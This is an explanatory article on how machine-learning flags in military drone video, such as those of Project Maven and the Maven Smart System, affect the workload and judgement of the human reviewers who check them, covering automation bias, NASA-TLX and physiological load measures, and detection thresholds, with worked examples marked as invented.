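# Cognitive load and human control when AI flags targets in military drone video

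## How a target is flagged and who reviews it

Armed forces use drone video to find people, vehicles and buildings that they may decide to attack. Until about 2017, people did nearly all of the searching. Machine-learning software now does much of the first search by marking objects in the video as possible targets, and a person decides whether each mark is right. Psychologists, engineers and military researchers have studied how this affects the reviewer. The marks may save effort or add to it, and they draw attention towards some parts of the picture and away from others. The reviewer also sees the software's classification, often with little time to check it. Since the reviewer is supposed to be the human check on the software, it matters a good deal whether they can catch a wrong mark.

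For example, a drone might film a pickup truck stopping beside a farm building. The drone produces *full-motion video*, which is continuous video that people watch live or soon after recording. A detector, which is software trained to recognise kinds of object, draws a box around the truck and labels it an armed vehicle. This mark is called a *flag*. The *reviewer* is the person who looks at the flag and accepts it, rejects it or asks for more information. The commander who authorises a strike is usually someone else. *Cognitive load*, or mental workload, is the share of the reviewer's limited mental capacity that the task takes up.

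### More video than people could watch

The military began automating video analysis because it had too few analysts to watch the footage. Allen (2017) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a single drone produced many terabytes of data a day, and that a team of analysts working round the clock could exploit only a fraction of it. Nobody looked at most of the rest. Much of the work was tedious. Analysts counted cars or people on a screen and typed the totals into a spreadsheet or slide. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then a senior Pentagon intelligence official, said analysts stared at video for 6 to 11 hours at a time, according to AIwire (2017). Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017) described adding 1,000 more analysts as neither realistic nor feasible.

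*Application of the Augmented Operator Function Model for Developing Performance Metrics* (Paul, 2013), a master's thesis, describes how imagery analysts work. Analysts search the imagery for answers to specific questions, which collection staff draw from commanders' requests for information. A mission chief talks to the pilot and the sensor operator, and an imagery supervisor passes information between the chief and the analysts. Paul estimated that analysts spend 80% of their time finding items of interest, which leaves 20% for working out what they mean. Recognition software already existed, but it produced too many false positives and false negatives. Paul thought that a detector too weak to identify objects with certainty could still lighten the work by filtering out irrelevant parts of the imagery.

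### From Project Maven to the Maven Smart System

In April 2017 Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, signed the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). He gave the new team the job of automating part of the analysis of drone video in the campaign against the Islamic State, starting with software to detect objects, classify them and alert analysts. He expected this to "reduce the human factors burden" of the work and yield more usable intelligence. Jack Shanahan, who directed the project, explained in OTH Journal's *Interview with Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan* (2018) that the name came from another Pentagon office's existing Project Maven for overhead imagery, which his team joined.

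Outside experts had advised the department to begin with a narrow, data-rich problem where no lives were at stake and an occasional failure would do little harm. Counting cars in video seemed to fit. The first detectors covered 38 classes of object, and people had to label more than 150,000 images by hand to train them. Analysts had the first versions in December 2017, about six months after the money arrived. Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the project day to day, said in the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End* that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon". Allen was less sure that the problem would stay narrow, and pointed out at the time that the same footage can help determine whether a person is taking part in hostilities and may therefore be attacked.

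Cukor wanted to take AI beyond intelligence analysis. Katrina Manson, a reporter who wrote a book about the project, told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that much of his effort went into getting AI past the intelligence offices and straight to the people who run operations. Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over as the main contractor. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps then developed the software through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which soldiers and programmers practised the whole sequence from finding a target to firing at it. The software, called the Maven Smart System, highlights images for analysts and then carries the request for a strike up the chain of command. For *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) attended one of the development exercises and interviewed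 participants. She reports that a cell of roughly 20 people using the system matched the performance of a targeting cell in the Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000 staff. Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed. These figures describe output and staffing but don't show how many of the decisions were right.

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes two meanings of "Maven". Project Maven is the wider programme, which includes the detectors. The Maven Smart System is a platform that displays the detectors' findings alongside other data. At US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, it drew on 179 data sources in 2024. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) cites an official's estimate that the system has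 replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier ones. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, a rise that a Pentagon official linked to the war with Iran. In October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Maven began as a tool for counting cars and is now a general platform for targeting, in which reviewers of video flags work.

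### The truck's path to a strike decision

In that workplace the truck first appears as a yellow box on a live video feed. So far only software has acted. A detector has matched patterns in the image to classes of object that people labelled in its training data. Paul describes a gap between what analysts are looking for, which they define in abstract terms (a threat to a convoy, say), and the data, which describe only the physical scene. The flag can show that an armed vehicle is at a certain spot, but not whose vehicle it is or what the driver intends.

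The reviewer makes the first human judgement. He or she can see the picture and its label, look at any earlier footage from the drone, and compare the truck with other sources covering the same place, such as radar, intercepted signals or written reports. This comparison used to be slow because the sources were on separate systems, and analysts sometimes worked from printouts. Cukor claimed that people once spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. The Maven Smart System puts the sources on one map. This speeds up thorough checks, but also cursory ones, because a reviewer can accept the label with very little effort.

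If the reviewer accepts the flag, the truck is still only an object that someone believes to be an armed vehicle. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the American manual on targeting, a target must perform a function for the adversary, and whoever nominates it must explain how it relates to the commander's objectives. People must therefore make a second judgement, about what the truck is used for. Staff collect the evidence and its sources in an electronic target folder, and intelligence agencies vet the target. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online* describes this procedure for a building that might be a weapons store or a shop full of civilians.

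How long this takes depends on the kind of target. Deliberate targeting covers targets that planners already know about and can schedule. Dynamic targeting covers those that turn up during current operations, usually within the present 24 hours, such as a truck that has just stopped by a farm. Trained staff estimate the harm to civilians and property nearby. A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises on the law of war and the rules of engagement, but a commander makes the decision. The manual forbids basing that decision on the casualty estimate alone. If the expected harm exceeds limits set for the region, the case goes up to the secretary of defense or the president. In a January 2023 exercise, the 18th Airborne Corps and Central Command showed that they could complete even this review within two hours, according to the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T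 Employment*.

The people who judge the target later see less of the truck than the reviewer did. Under the manual, staff condense each target folder for a planned strike into a brief, and the senior commander normally hears a summary of the whole plan before approving, rejecting or changing it. A commander handling a dynamic strike may well watch the live feed. But the lawyer's advice and the civilian harm estimate both start from a description of the target, so if the reviewer has wrongly confirmed an armed vehicle, everyone who works on the strike afterwards can be careful and still rely on that mistake. This is the main reason to study the reviewer closely, even though he or she authorises nothing.

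The manual sets out how targeting should run, but software has since brought the steps closer together. In the public demonstrations that CSIS describes, one user selects a detected target, compares the aircraft or weapons that could strike it by time, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result. The approvals can remain in place, but there may be fewer handovers between people, each of which gave someone new a chance to look at the picture.

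The chain is even shorter in an infantry squad. Lafontaine (2025), in *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS*, describes an Army trial in which a small drone searched an area by itself and sent back the targets it detected. A sergeant who tried it liked being able to "choose which one to nominate and call for engagement". The Army had not yet fielded the technology, but a single soldier using it would both review and nominate targets, probably while doing other things.

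### Detectors and database rankings

The truck's reviewer has a great advantage because the evidence for the flag is visible, so the reviewer can look at the same pixels and disagree. Other targeting software doesn't allow this. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) contrasts Maven's computer vision with Gospel and Lavender, two Israeli systems that generate targeting recommendations and search large databases of suspected combatants. If a system of that sort puts a man's name on a list, no picture shows that he is a combatant. A reviewer would have to go back through the records behind the recommendation or find independent evidence.

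Most of the experiments on reviewers concern flags in images or video. Their results apply to ranked names only by analogy, and the analogy is weakest where checking is hardest. Whole products also don't divide neatly into these two kinds. The Maven Smart System contains an algorithm that ranks the weapons available for a strike, and a former technology chief of the project told Manson that language models can search for patterns across thousands of detections. All of these are *decision-support systems*, meaning software that recommends or ranks options and leaves the choice to a person. For any particular recommendation, it is worth asking what the reviewer could look at.

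### Ways to be wrong about a truck

If the truck by the farm is carrying irrigation pipe that the detector mistook for a gun, the flag is a *false alarm*. If a second truck drives past with a machine gun under a tarpaulin and the detector draws no box around it, that is a *miss*. How often each happens depends partly on the *base rate*, the share of all objects examined that are targets. If 1,000 vehicles cross the feed in a day and five are armed, the base rate is 0.5%.

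*Compliance* means acting on a box when it appears, and *reliance* means assuming that a road without boxes is clear. One can weaken while the other persists, as when a reviewer worn down by false alarms starts to ignore boxes but still takes an empty screen as proof that nothing is there.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn and colleagues divide it into errors of commission and errors of omission. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when a reviewer confirms the pipe as a gun with the pipe in plain view. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because no alert came, as when a reviewer who would have spotted the tarpaulin truck unaided misses it after giving up the search because the detector was on. The opposite error is *algorithm aversion*, rejecting correct advice because it comes from a machine.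 Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as an example. By their account, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

A reviewer can wrongly accept a flag without automation bias. A pipe may look so much like a gun that anyone would mistake it for one, even without a box drawn around it. To show automation bias, an experimenter needs to compare reviewers who see the algorithm's flag with people who judge the same picture unaided or, as in the experiment by Kahn and colleagues, with people who get advice from a human analyst instead. Accident reports seldom include such a comparison, so it is much harder to tell what the algorithm contributed to a mistake in a real strike.

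The remedy most authors have in mind is *calibrated trust*, which rises and falls with how reliable the system is in the current conditions. A reviewer should trust the detector's box more in clear daylight than in dust, if the detector works better in daylight. Soldiers at Scarlet Dragon did something like this when they noticed that an algorithm worked less well as the weather changed and asked the developers to improve it. Calibrated trust is also part of what people want from *meaningful human control*, the demand that those who decide about a target have enough understanding, time and power for the decision to be theirs. Governments and scholars dispute what that requires.

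### Teammate or tool

Much of the research is called *human-machine teaming*. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, define this as a partnership in which humans and machines pursue a shared objective through interaction and communication. They rank it above interaction through an interface, and argue that as AI improves, machines must become "effective teammates rather than mere tools". Teams work better when members share an understanding of the task and of each other's roles, so researchers in this field study how people come to understand what the machine can do and how trust between the two develops.

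Researchers who prefer "tool" object that "teammate" suggests something that can explain a judgement and take the blame for it, as a human can. If the strike on the truck was a mistake, nobody can hold the detector to account, and talk of a partnership may obscure the fact that people bear all of the responsibility. Kahn and colleagues trace automation bias partly to users who believe a system can decide more than it was designed to. Calling the detector a "teammate" could plausibly encourage that belief, though this is a guess about the effect of a word. "Tool" is in any case the more accurate description of a detector that draws boxes and has no further exchange with the reviewer.

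### Load, performance and trust

Claims about these systems often conflate how hard the work feels, how well people do it and how much they trust the machine. A reviewer who accepts every flag will probably find the shift easy and say the detector is trustworthy. His accuracy on the flagged objects is then the same as the detector's, so when it mistakes a pipe for a gun, he makes the same error. A colleague who checks every flag against radar and old footage may catch the error but feel exhausted and fall behind. Asking both reviewers how demanding the shift was would therefore make accepting every flag look like the better arrangement. Trust also differs from behaviour, since a reviewer may doubt the detector but accept its flag because forty more are waiting.

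A better detector does not solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Among Project Maven's founders, Work promised in his memo to lighten the burden on analysts, and Cukor hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or even three times as much work. To meet both goals at three times the volume, the effort spent on each hour of video must fall by more than two-thirds. If it falls by exactly two-thirds, the analyst reviews three times as much footage but is just as tired at the end of the day.

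## Measuring whether flags reduce the reviewer's load

Testing whether flags lighten the analysts' burden, as Work hoped, requires measuring cognitive load, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers infer it from what people say about a task, how well they do a second task at the same time, and changes in their eyes, heart and brain. These measures often disagree, and most produce a single number that can stay the same while the reviewer's work changes completely.

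### The NASA-TLX questionnaire

The most widely used questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. After finishing a task, a person rates it from 0 to 100 on mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. Brown, Folger and colleagues (2021) reproduce the wording they used in *Task Handoff Between Humans and Automation*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis. The mental demand question covers thinking, remembering, looking and searching, and the temporal demand question covers whether the pace felt leisurely or frantic.

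The performance scale runs from good at 0 to poor at 100, so a high rating means a heavier load on all six items. The direction is easy to get wrong. In the forms that Brown and colleagues reproduce, the scale runs this way after the first exercise but from poor to good after the next two, so a rating of 80 meant a bad result the first time and a good one afterwards.

In the full version, the person also compares the six items two at a time and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the load. Six items make 15 pairs. An item's weight is the number of times the person picks it, from 0 to 5, and the weights add up to 15. The overall score is

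overall load = sum of (weight × rating) ÷ 15

Suppose a reviewer watches an hour of drone video without flags and then a similar hour with them. The numbers here are invented.

| Item | Weight | Rating without flags | Rating with flags | Weight × rating, without | Weight × rating, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 5 | 70 | 45 | 350 | 225 |
| Time pressure | 4 | 50 | 75 | 200 | 300 |
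| Effort | 3 | 65 | 55 | 195 | 165 |
| Performance | 2 | 40 | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| Frustration | 1 | 35 | 60 | 35 | 60 |
| Physical demand | 0 | any | any | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 15 | | | 860 | 830 |
| Sum ÷ 15 | | | | **57.3** | **55.3** |

In the first hour, the reviewer searched roads and yards for anything that looked like a weapon. In the second, the detector did most of the searching, and she hurried to check each box before the next one appeared. Mental demand fell by 25 points and time pressure rose by 25, but the total score fell by only two, so someone who saw only the totals would conclude that the flags made almost no difference.

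Even the direction of the change depends on the weights. Many researchers skip the paired comparisons and average the six ratings. If the reviewer's rating for physical demand stays the same, her plain average rises by 2.5 points with flags, while her weighted score falls by 2. She might also answer the pairs differently after the second hour. If she now picked time pressure over mental demand, those two weights would swap and her weighted score with flags would be 57.3, the same as without them. Reporting the six ratings separately is much safer.

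Scores on the questionnaire do rise when this kind of work is harder. Tripp, Nelson and colleagues (2014), in *Investigation of the sensitivity of physiological, performance, and subjective measures*, tested it on 20 students and graduates of a school for intelligence analysts in Dayton, Ohio. The participants watched 60-second clips of real surveillance footage and counted things, such as the people entering a building. No software marked anything for them, so the experiment did not test an aid. Experienced analysts had rated the clips for difficulty, and the researchers used the easiest and hardest quarters. On the hard clips, the participants' counts were much further off and their NASA-TLX scores were higher.

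However, only two of the six items, mental demand and effort, rose reliably. Time pressure didn't, perhaps because every clip lasted a minute regardless of difficulty. An experiment that shows flags on short, separate clips could also miss the time pressure that a continuous stream of flags creates.

A test of flags needs to use the same footage and identical tasks with and without flags, with some reviewers seeing the flagged version first and others seeing it second. Tripp and colleagues recommended matching footage and tasks after they compared full-motion video with wide-area imagery, which covers a large area at lower resolution. Experts had told them that wide-area imagery was harder to work with, but the trainees' load scores showed no such difference. The clips and counting tasks differed between the two kinds of imagery, and the researchers suspected that the expert who wrote the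 tasks had unintentionally made the wide-area ones easier.

### Second tasks, eyes and heartbeats

People fill in the NASA-TLX after the work, so a calm hour with five very demanding minutes may get a middling score. A small second task, such as responding to a tone, can track load during the work. Responses slow down or stop when the main task takes up most of a person's capacity. *Cognitive Load Assessment for Intelligence Analysts through FMV (FMV) Analytics* (Wilson and Patel, 2015) describes an Army evaluation that used tones with working video analysts. Accuracy and reaction times were about the same with and without the aid under test, except that one analyst failed to respond to several tones during one aided mission. That analyst may have been overloaded, or may just have stopped bothering with the tones. Tones also take up hearing, while most of a reviewer's work is visual, so someone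 with enough spare attention to respond to a tone may not have enough to watch another video feed.

Eye trackers don't require an extra task. They record pupil width, blinks, *fixations* (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) and *saccades* (the jumps between them). Pupils usually widen as mental effort increases, but in the experiment by Tripp and colleagues they shrank on the hard clips. One possible explanation, based on earlier research, is that pupils widen as memory load grows but narrow again when it becomes very high. The data may also have been bad, since the tracker's signal was worse on the hard clips, perhaps because people moved their heads more. Pupils also react to light, and the researchers hadn't matched the brightness of the clips. The pupil result could also be chance, because it was barely statistically significant and they tested many eye measures without correcting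 for the number of tests. They were most confident in the finding that blinks were shorter on hard clips, which matches earlier studies.

Flags also make eye-tracking data harder to interpret because they change where people look. *Investigation of Human Monitoring Capabilities for Multiple Watch Windows* found that the number of fixations rose linearly with the number of video windows. More fixations may mean only that there are more places to look. If a detector draws ten boxes and the reviewer's gaze jumps from one to the next, the eye tracker would record a different pattern than if the reviewer searched unaided, even if both tasks were equally tiring.

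Eye tracking also reveals little about what a reviewer understands. A reviewer can look straight at an irrigation pipe inside a box labelled "armed vehicle" and not notice that it is a pipe. Matzen, Stites and colleagues (2018) therefore combined eye tracking with recordings of brain activity in *Patterns of Analyst Attention*, a pilot project at Sandia National Laboratories. The eye tracker showed what a person looked at, and the brain recordings were meant to show whether and how the person processed it.

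*Heart-rate variability*, the variation in the time between heartbeats, tends to fall under mental effort, but measuring it has not been much use with people sitting at screens. Tripp and colleagues found no significant difference between easy and hard clips in either heart rate or its variability, and Brown and colleagues found none between the conditions of their experiment. Results from flying are clearer. *Applications of Machine Learning in Assessing Cognitive Load* (2025), a review of research on drone operators and people in similar jobs, describes a study of simulated flight in which climbing turns raised heart rate and lowered its variability. A heart monitor might therefore detect overload in someone flying a drone but miss it in someone reviewing the drone's video.

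### Brain measures and machine learning

*Electroencephalography* (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It can follow changes within milliseconds, but blinks and head movements add noise. *Functional near-infrared spectroscopy* (fNIRS) shines light through the skull to track oxygen in the blood near the brain's surface, which changes more slowly than electrical activity. Researchers can use either method to estimate load continuously without interrupting the work, but both are inconvenient to set up. In the evaluation that Wilson and Patel describe, each EEG participant came in an hour early for simple tests of attention and rest, which the researchers used to build a model of that person's brain activity.

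Raw signals of this kind are too complicated to read by eye, so many researchers train machine-learning models to turn them into an estimate such as "low" or "high" load. *Applications of Machine Learning in Assessing Cognitive Load* covers 38 studies, 28 of which estimate load in drone operators, pilots, air traffic controllers or people in similar jobs. Reported accuracy varies widely. A model using EEG from people flying a simulator in good and bad weather was right 66.4% of the time, one using fNIRS during simulated equipment failures 88.74%, and one using facial expressions during simulated landings 99.87%.

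The studies behind these percentages used different tasks and different numbers of load levels, and according to the review, their results shouldn't be compared directly. The percentages therefore don't show that facial measures indicate load better than brain measures. Most of the studies had only about 20 participants, so a model could learn the quirks of those people and then do badly with anyone else. A stricter test is to train the model on all but one participant and then try it on that person. Many of the models also distinguish only low load from high, leaving out the middle range, where a reviewer may be starting to make mistakes.

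A more basic problem is the load labels used to train the models, which researchers often take from NASA-TLX scores or from how difficult they made the task. A model trained on total NASA-TLX scores would treat the two hours in the worked example as nearly identical. One trained on task difficulty might learn to recognise the scenario instead of the strain on the person. The review is useful for choosing instruments, but its studies were designed to estimate load or improve training, and they did not compare reviewers with and without a real detector's flags.

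### What happened when people got help

The obvious experiment would give the same reviewers comparable footage with and without flags from a real detector, and measure their load each time. None of the researchers discussed here ran it. The closest match is the Army's June 2014 evaluation of the Advanced Video Activity Analytics system at Fort Huachuca, Arizona, described by Wilson and Patel. The system's first stated goal was to "reduce the human factors burden" of analysing video for signs of roadside bombs. Robert Work used the same phrase for Project Maven three years later.

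The participants were experienced soldiers who worked as video analysts. They had ten minutes for each of four scenarios, in which they searched stored video for a specific target and noted anything else of military interest. In two of the scenarios, they could exclude poor video with a filter that rated the quality of the footage. The filter didn't detect objects or draw boxes, but the Army planned to test object detection next.

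With the filter, a search returned an average of 6.3 videos instead of 14.1, and analysts opened 3.7 instead of 5.4. They found 80% of the main targets, up from 57%. Finding one took them about six minutes on average, compared with two and a half without the filter. These averages include only the targets that people found, so they may not mean that the filter slowed the search. Wilson and Patel think that analysts without the filter found mostly the obvious targets, which would make the unaided searches look faster than they were.

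For the six analysts with EEG results, a commercial model estimated the same average probability of high workload, 0.65, in both conditions. The researchers also collected NASA-TLX ratings but didn't report the scores. There were too few participants for standard statistical tests, so the improvement in targets found is only a promising sign, and the unchanged EEG result is weak evidence that load stayed the same. If both results are right, the analysts worked just as hard and used the help to find more targets in their ten minutes.

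In 2021, Brown and colleagues tested a different kind of help, which did not involve detecting targets. Their 20 participants, military officers and civilian staff at the Naval Postgraduate School, directed fire engines in a computer game. They believed that software was helping by refilling the engines with water, but a member of the research team was playing its part from another room, following a script. The supposed automation could take one refilling job per message in the first ten-minute game, two in the second, and three in the third, when it could also offer to do more.

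The median number of jobs people handed over rose from 14 in the first game to 20.5 in the third, while the number of messages they sent barely changed. None of the six NASA-TLX workload ratings changed significantly. Everyone played the games in the same order, so any effect of the automation is hard to separate from practice, which may have made the later games easier. Brown and colleagues suspected that task difficulty and screen design mattered more than how much the automation could do.

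The most useful result was unplanned and came from participants missing a message. During each game a second fire broke out, and the "automation" reported it in a silent chat window. Only four of the first ten participants noticed the second fire. Several of the others thought they had finished and reported falling load, which the researchers asked them to rate from 1 to 100 about every minute. Among these ten, load appeared to fall as the automation improved. For the next ten, a researcher pointed out the message if they had missed it by the fifth minute, and the difference between the games was no longer significant. A reviewer who overlooks a flag may likewise report low load, so load scores need to be read alongside a record of what the reviewer missed.

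Mullins and Fiore (2025), in *A Cognitive Efficiency Approach to Assessing Workload-Performance Trade-Offs in Human-Autonomy Teams*, argue that load matters mainly in relation to what people achieve with it. They studied two teams of 14 American soldiers, who operated crewed and robotic vehicles in simulated combat. Each team completed ten missions over five days. In half the missions, the soldiers had a decision-support system that suggested when to switch tasks or call a planned manoeuvre, and a tool for passing tasks to each other. A target-recognition system highlighted enemy forces for the gunners, apparently in every mission. The comparison therefore tests the coordination tools and can't show how the highlighting affected the gunners' load.

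Mullins and Fiore used the NASA-TLX without its performance item, since they wanted to keep load and performance apart. They then calculated

efficiency = standardised performance − standardised load

Standardising expresses each result as its distance from the average in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the scores spread. Performance was the time the team took to finish the mission. Efficiency was about half a standard deviation higher with the support system. The team whose members knew each other less well gained more, rising from −0.70 to 0.00, while the other team rose from −0.27 to −0.07. The soldiers also used more words associated with insight and spoke in a more positive tone, which may mean they had attention to spare.

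This score is better than load alone for detecting a system that makes people work harder without performing better. But a one-unit rise could come from faster missions, lighter load or both, and Mullins and Fiore don't report the load ratings separately. They write as if load rose and performance rose more, but the published figures don't show whether that happened. Mission time is also a risky performance measure for reviewing flags, since a reviewer who accepted every flag would get an excellent efficiency score by finishing quickly. For this job, performance would have to include wrong flags accepted and real targets missed.

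For *Application of the Augmented Operator Function Model for Developing Cognitive Metrics*, the Air Force version of Paul's Wright State University thesis, Paul, Fendley and Gibbs (2013) interviewed people with experience of surveillance work. They broke four kinds of mission into steps, including a scan of a route for roadside bombs and a watch for threats to a convoy. For each step they recorded the demands on the analyst's attention, memory and judgement, and subject experts then checked the resulting models. The study did not use a real detector or compare load with and without help. The models list places where an aid might make a difference, which is a good starting point for an experiment but not a substitute for one.

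### From searching to checking

Paul's estimate that analysts spend 80% of their time finding things suggests that flags could save a great deal of work, but the net saving depends on how long the flags take to check. Suppose a reviewer needs 60 minutes for a batch of video, including 48 minutes of searching, and a detector cuts the searching to 18 minutes. That saves her 30 minutes. If a proper check takes 20 seconds, 90 flags will use up all the time saved. With 45 flags she finishes 15 minutes early. With 150 she needs 20 minutes more than she did without the detector, and if she still has to finish within the hour, she has only 12 seconds per flag.

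These figures are invented, and minutes aren't the same as load, but the calculation shows why the number of flags matters so much. False alarms can easily make up most of them. The calculation also shows why the work may feel different even at the break-even point. When searching, the reviewer decides where to look and when to move on. Checking flags involves a series of separate decisions at a pace the detector largely sets, and someone can later hold each decision against her. On the NASA-TLX, moving from searching to checking would tend to lower mental demand and raise time pressure and frustration, as in the worked example.

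Load is most likely to fall when the detector lets the reviewer skip long stretches of empty video, the flags are few and quick to check, and her superiors don't fill the time she saves with more work. The last condition is probably the hardest to meet. In the Army evaluation, analysts opened fewer videos but still worked the full ten minutes, and their EEG showed no drop in load. Skipping video also risks missing a target that the detector didn't flag, such as a truck with a machine gun under a tarpaulin.

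A reviewer who refuses that bet keeps searching the whole picture and checks the flags as well, so her load may well go up. Load can also rise when people have to monitor the help itself. In the second half of the firefighting experiment, median load was 60 in the first game, 67.5 in the second and 50 in the third. The differences weren't significant, but Brown and colleagues wondered whether the second game felt harder because people had to send messages and also watch the chat window. Mullins and Fiore found that commanders gained much less from decision support than drivers and gunners did, and thought this was because commanders had to judge each suggestion before passing it on. A reviewer of flags is in a similar position, since most of the job is judging the machine's suggestions.

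Some researchers would adjust the amount of help to the person's state. *Dynamically Managing Task Allocation Between Humans and Machines in Surveillance Operations*, published by Mobility Engineering, describes work by Mary Frame and Alan Boydstun for the Air Force. They found that switching automation on and off according to factors such as workload and fatigue brought more benefit than replacing people with it. To do this for flags, the system would need a reliable live measure of the reviewer's load. In the trainee experiment, heart rate didn't distinguish easy video from hard, and pupils changed in the opposite direction from what most studies would predict. For now, a supervisor would learn more from the six NASA-TLX ratings, the time spent on each flag and a count of what the reviewer missed.

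## Choosing how readily the detector raises a flag

A reviewer's load depends heavily on how many flags appear, and whoever sets up the detector can largely choose that number. A typical detector scores each object on how closely it resembles a target and flags it by drawing a box around it if the score is above a *threshold*. Lowering the threshold adds boxes, a few on armed trucks the detector would otherwise have missed and the rest on irrigation pipes, shadows and farm machinery.

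### Sensitivity and response bias

Engineers and psychologists describe this trade-off with *signal detection theory*, a mathematical treatment of decisions made on uncertain evidence. Besides false alarms and misses, a detector can produce hits, which are flags on real targets, and correct rejections, which are harmless objects left unflagged. The hit rate is the share of real targets that are flagged. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless objects that are flagged, so a false-alarm rate of 2% doesn't mean that 2% of the flags are wrong.

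Armed trucks mostly get high scores and harmless trucks mostly get low ones, but the scores overlap because some pipes look like guns and some guns are half hidden. Any threshold within the overlap produces both false alarms and misses. Raising it reduces false alarms but adds misses, and lowering it does the reverse. Reducing both at once requires more separation between the two sets of scores, for instance by training the detector on better examples or flying the camera closer.

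*Sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", measures how far apart the scores are:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, a dissertation on how people use alarms, puts guessing at a d′ of 0 and near-perfect detection at 5. *Response bias*, written c, describes where the threshold lies:

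c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A detector is biased against flagging when c is positive and towards flagging when c is negative. Some writers, including Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018) in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, use "sensitivity" to mean the threshold instead. In their sense, a more sensitive device flags more things but may be no better at telling a gun from a pipe.

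### Why most flags can be wrong

Reviewers never see the hit rate or the false-alarm rate directly. They see flags, and what matters to them is how many of those are correct:

share of flags that are correct = correct flags ÷ (correct flags + false flags)

Statisticians call this the *positive predictive value*. It depends on the base rate as well as on the detector. If b is the base rate, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share is

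(b × h) ÷ [(b × h) + (1 − b) × f]

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a detector examines 10,000 objects, of which 20 are targets. At a lenient setting, it finds 95% of the targets and wrongly flags 2% of the other objects. At a strict setting, it finds 80% of the targets and wrongly flags 0.2% of the other objects. Suppose reviewers accept 95% of the correct flags and 10% of the false ones, and spend 20 seconds on each flag.

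| | Lenient setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Targets flagged, out of 20 | 19 | 16 |
| Targets left unflagged | 1 | 4 |
| Harmless objects flagged, out of 9,980 | about 200 | about 20 |
| Share of flags that are correct | under 9% | about 44% |
| Time needed to check the flags | 73 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Correct flags that reviewers accept | about 18 | about 15 |
| False flags that reviewers accept | about 20 | about 2 |

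A false-alarm rate of 2% produces about 200 false alarms because it applies to 9,980 harmless objects, while the hit rate applies to only 20 targets. Even the lenient setting is slightly biased against raising a flag by the usual measure, c, which is about 0.2 there and 1.0 at the strict setting. Sensitivity, d′, is about 3.7 at both settings, so they are two thresholds on the same fairly good detector.

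The base rate can change the share of flags that are correct even when the software stays the same. If 200 of the 10,000 objects were targets, the lenient setting would give 190 correct flags and 196 false ones, so about half the flags would be correct. A detector tested on footage full of military vehicles may therefore give reviewers a larger share of false flags when the drone moves to a quiet farming district.

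Reviewers in the example reject 90% of the false flags at either setting. At the lenient setting, more than half of the flags they accept are still false, because so many false flags reach them. Moving from strict to lenient adds about three confirmed targets and about 18 harmless objects confirmed by mistake, or six mistakes for each extra target. A missed target might be an armed truck that goes on to attack a convoy, and an object confirmed by mistake might be a farmer's truck. If nobody caught these mistakes later, the lenient setting would make sense only to someone who thought that missing a target was more than six times as bad as confirming a harmless object.

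That comparison assumes that reviewers miss every unflagged target. A reviewer may still find one, but only by continuing to search the video when no flag appears. It also assumes that reviewers accept the same proportions of correct and false flags at both settings, though experiments suggest that the setting changes how people respond.

### How false alarms and misses change behaviour

Joachim Meyer, who introduced the distinction between compliance and reliance in the early 2000s, linked each to a different kind of error. On his account, false alarms should weaken only compliance, because they give people reason to hesitate when a flag appears but no reason to distrust a screen without flags. Misses should weaken only reliance, since people who know the detector misses targets have reason to search for themselves but can still trust the flags it raises.

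In 2006, Dixon and Wickens tested the effects of false alarms and misses on pilots who flew a simulated drone while watching its gauges for faults. An alert helped the pilots monitor the gauges, and the researchers added either five false alarms or five misses to ten real faults. Schuler describes the effects of the two errors as relatively independent. Dixon and Wickens were less sure because false alarms also seemed to weaken reliance, but their measures were too coarse to settle the question.

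*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) describes a related experiment that tracked pilots' eyes. In it, 39 student pilots searched a drone's video for small, camouflaged targets while also watching the gauges. One group had no alert for gauge faults, and another had a perfect one. A third group's alert gave three false alarms and missed one of the ten faults. A fourth group's alert gave one false alarm and missed three faults.

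| | No alert | Perfect alert | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults detected when busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
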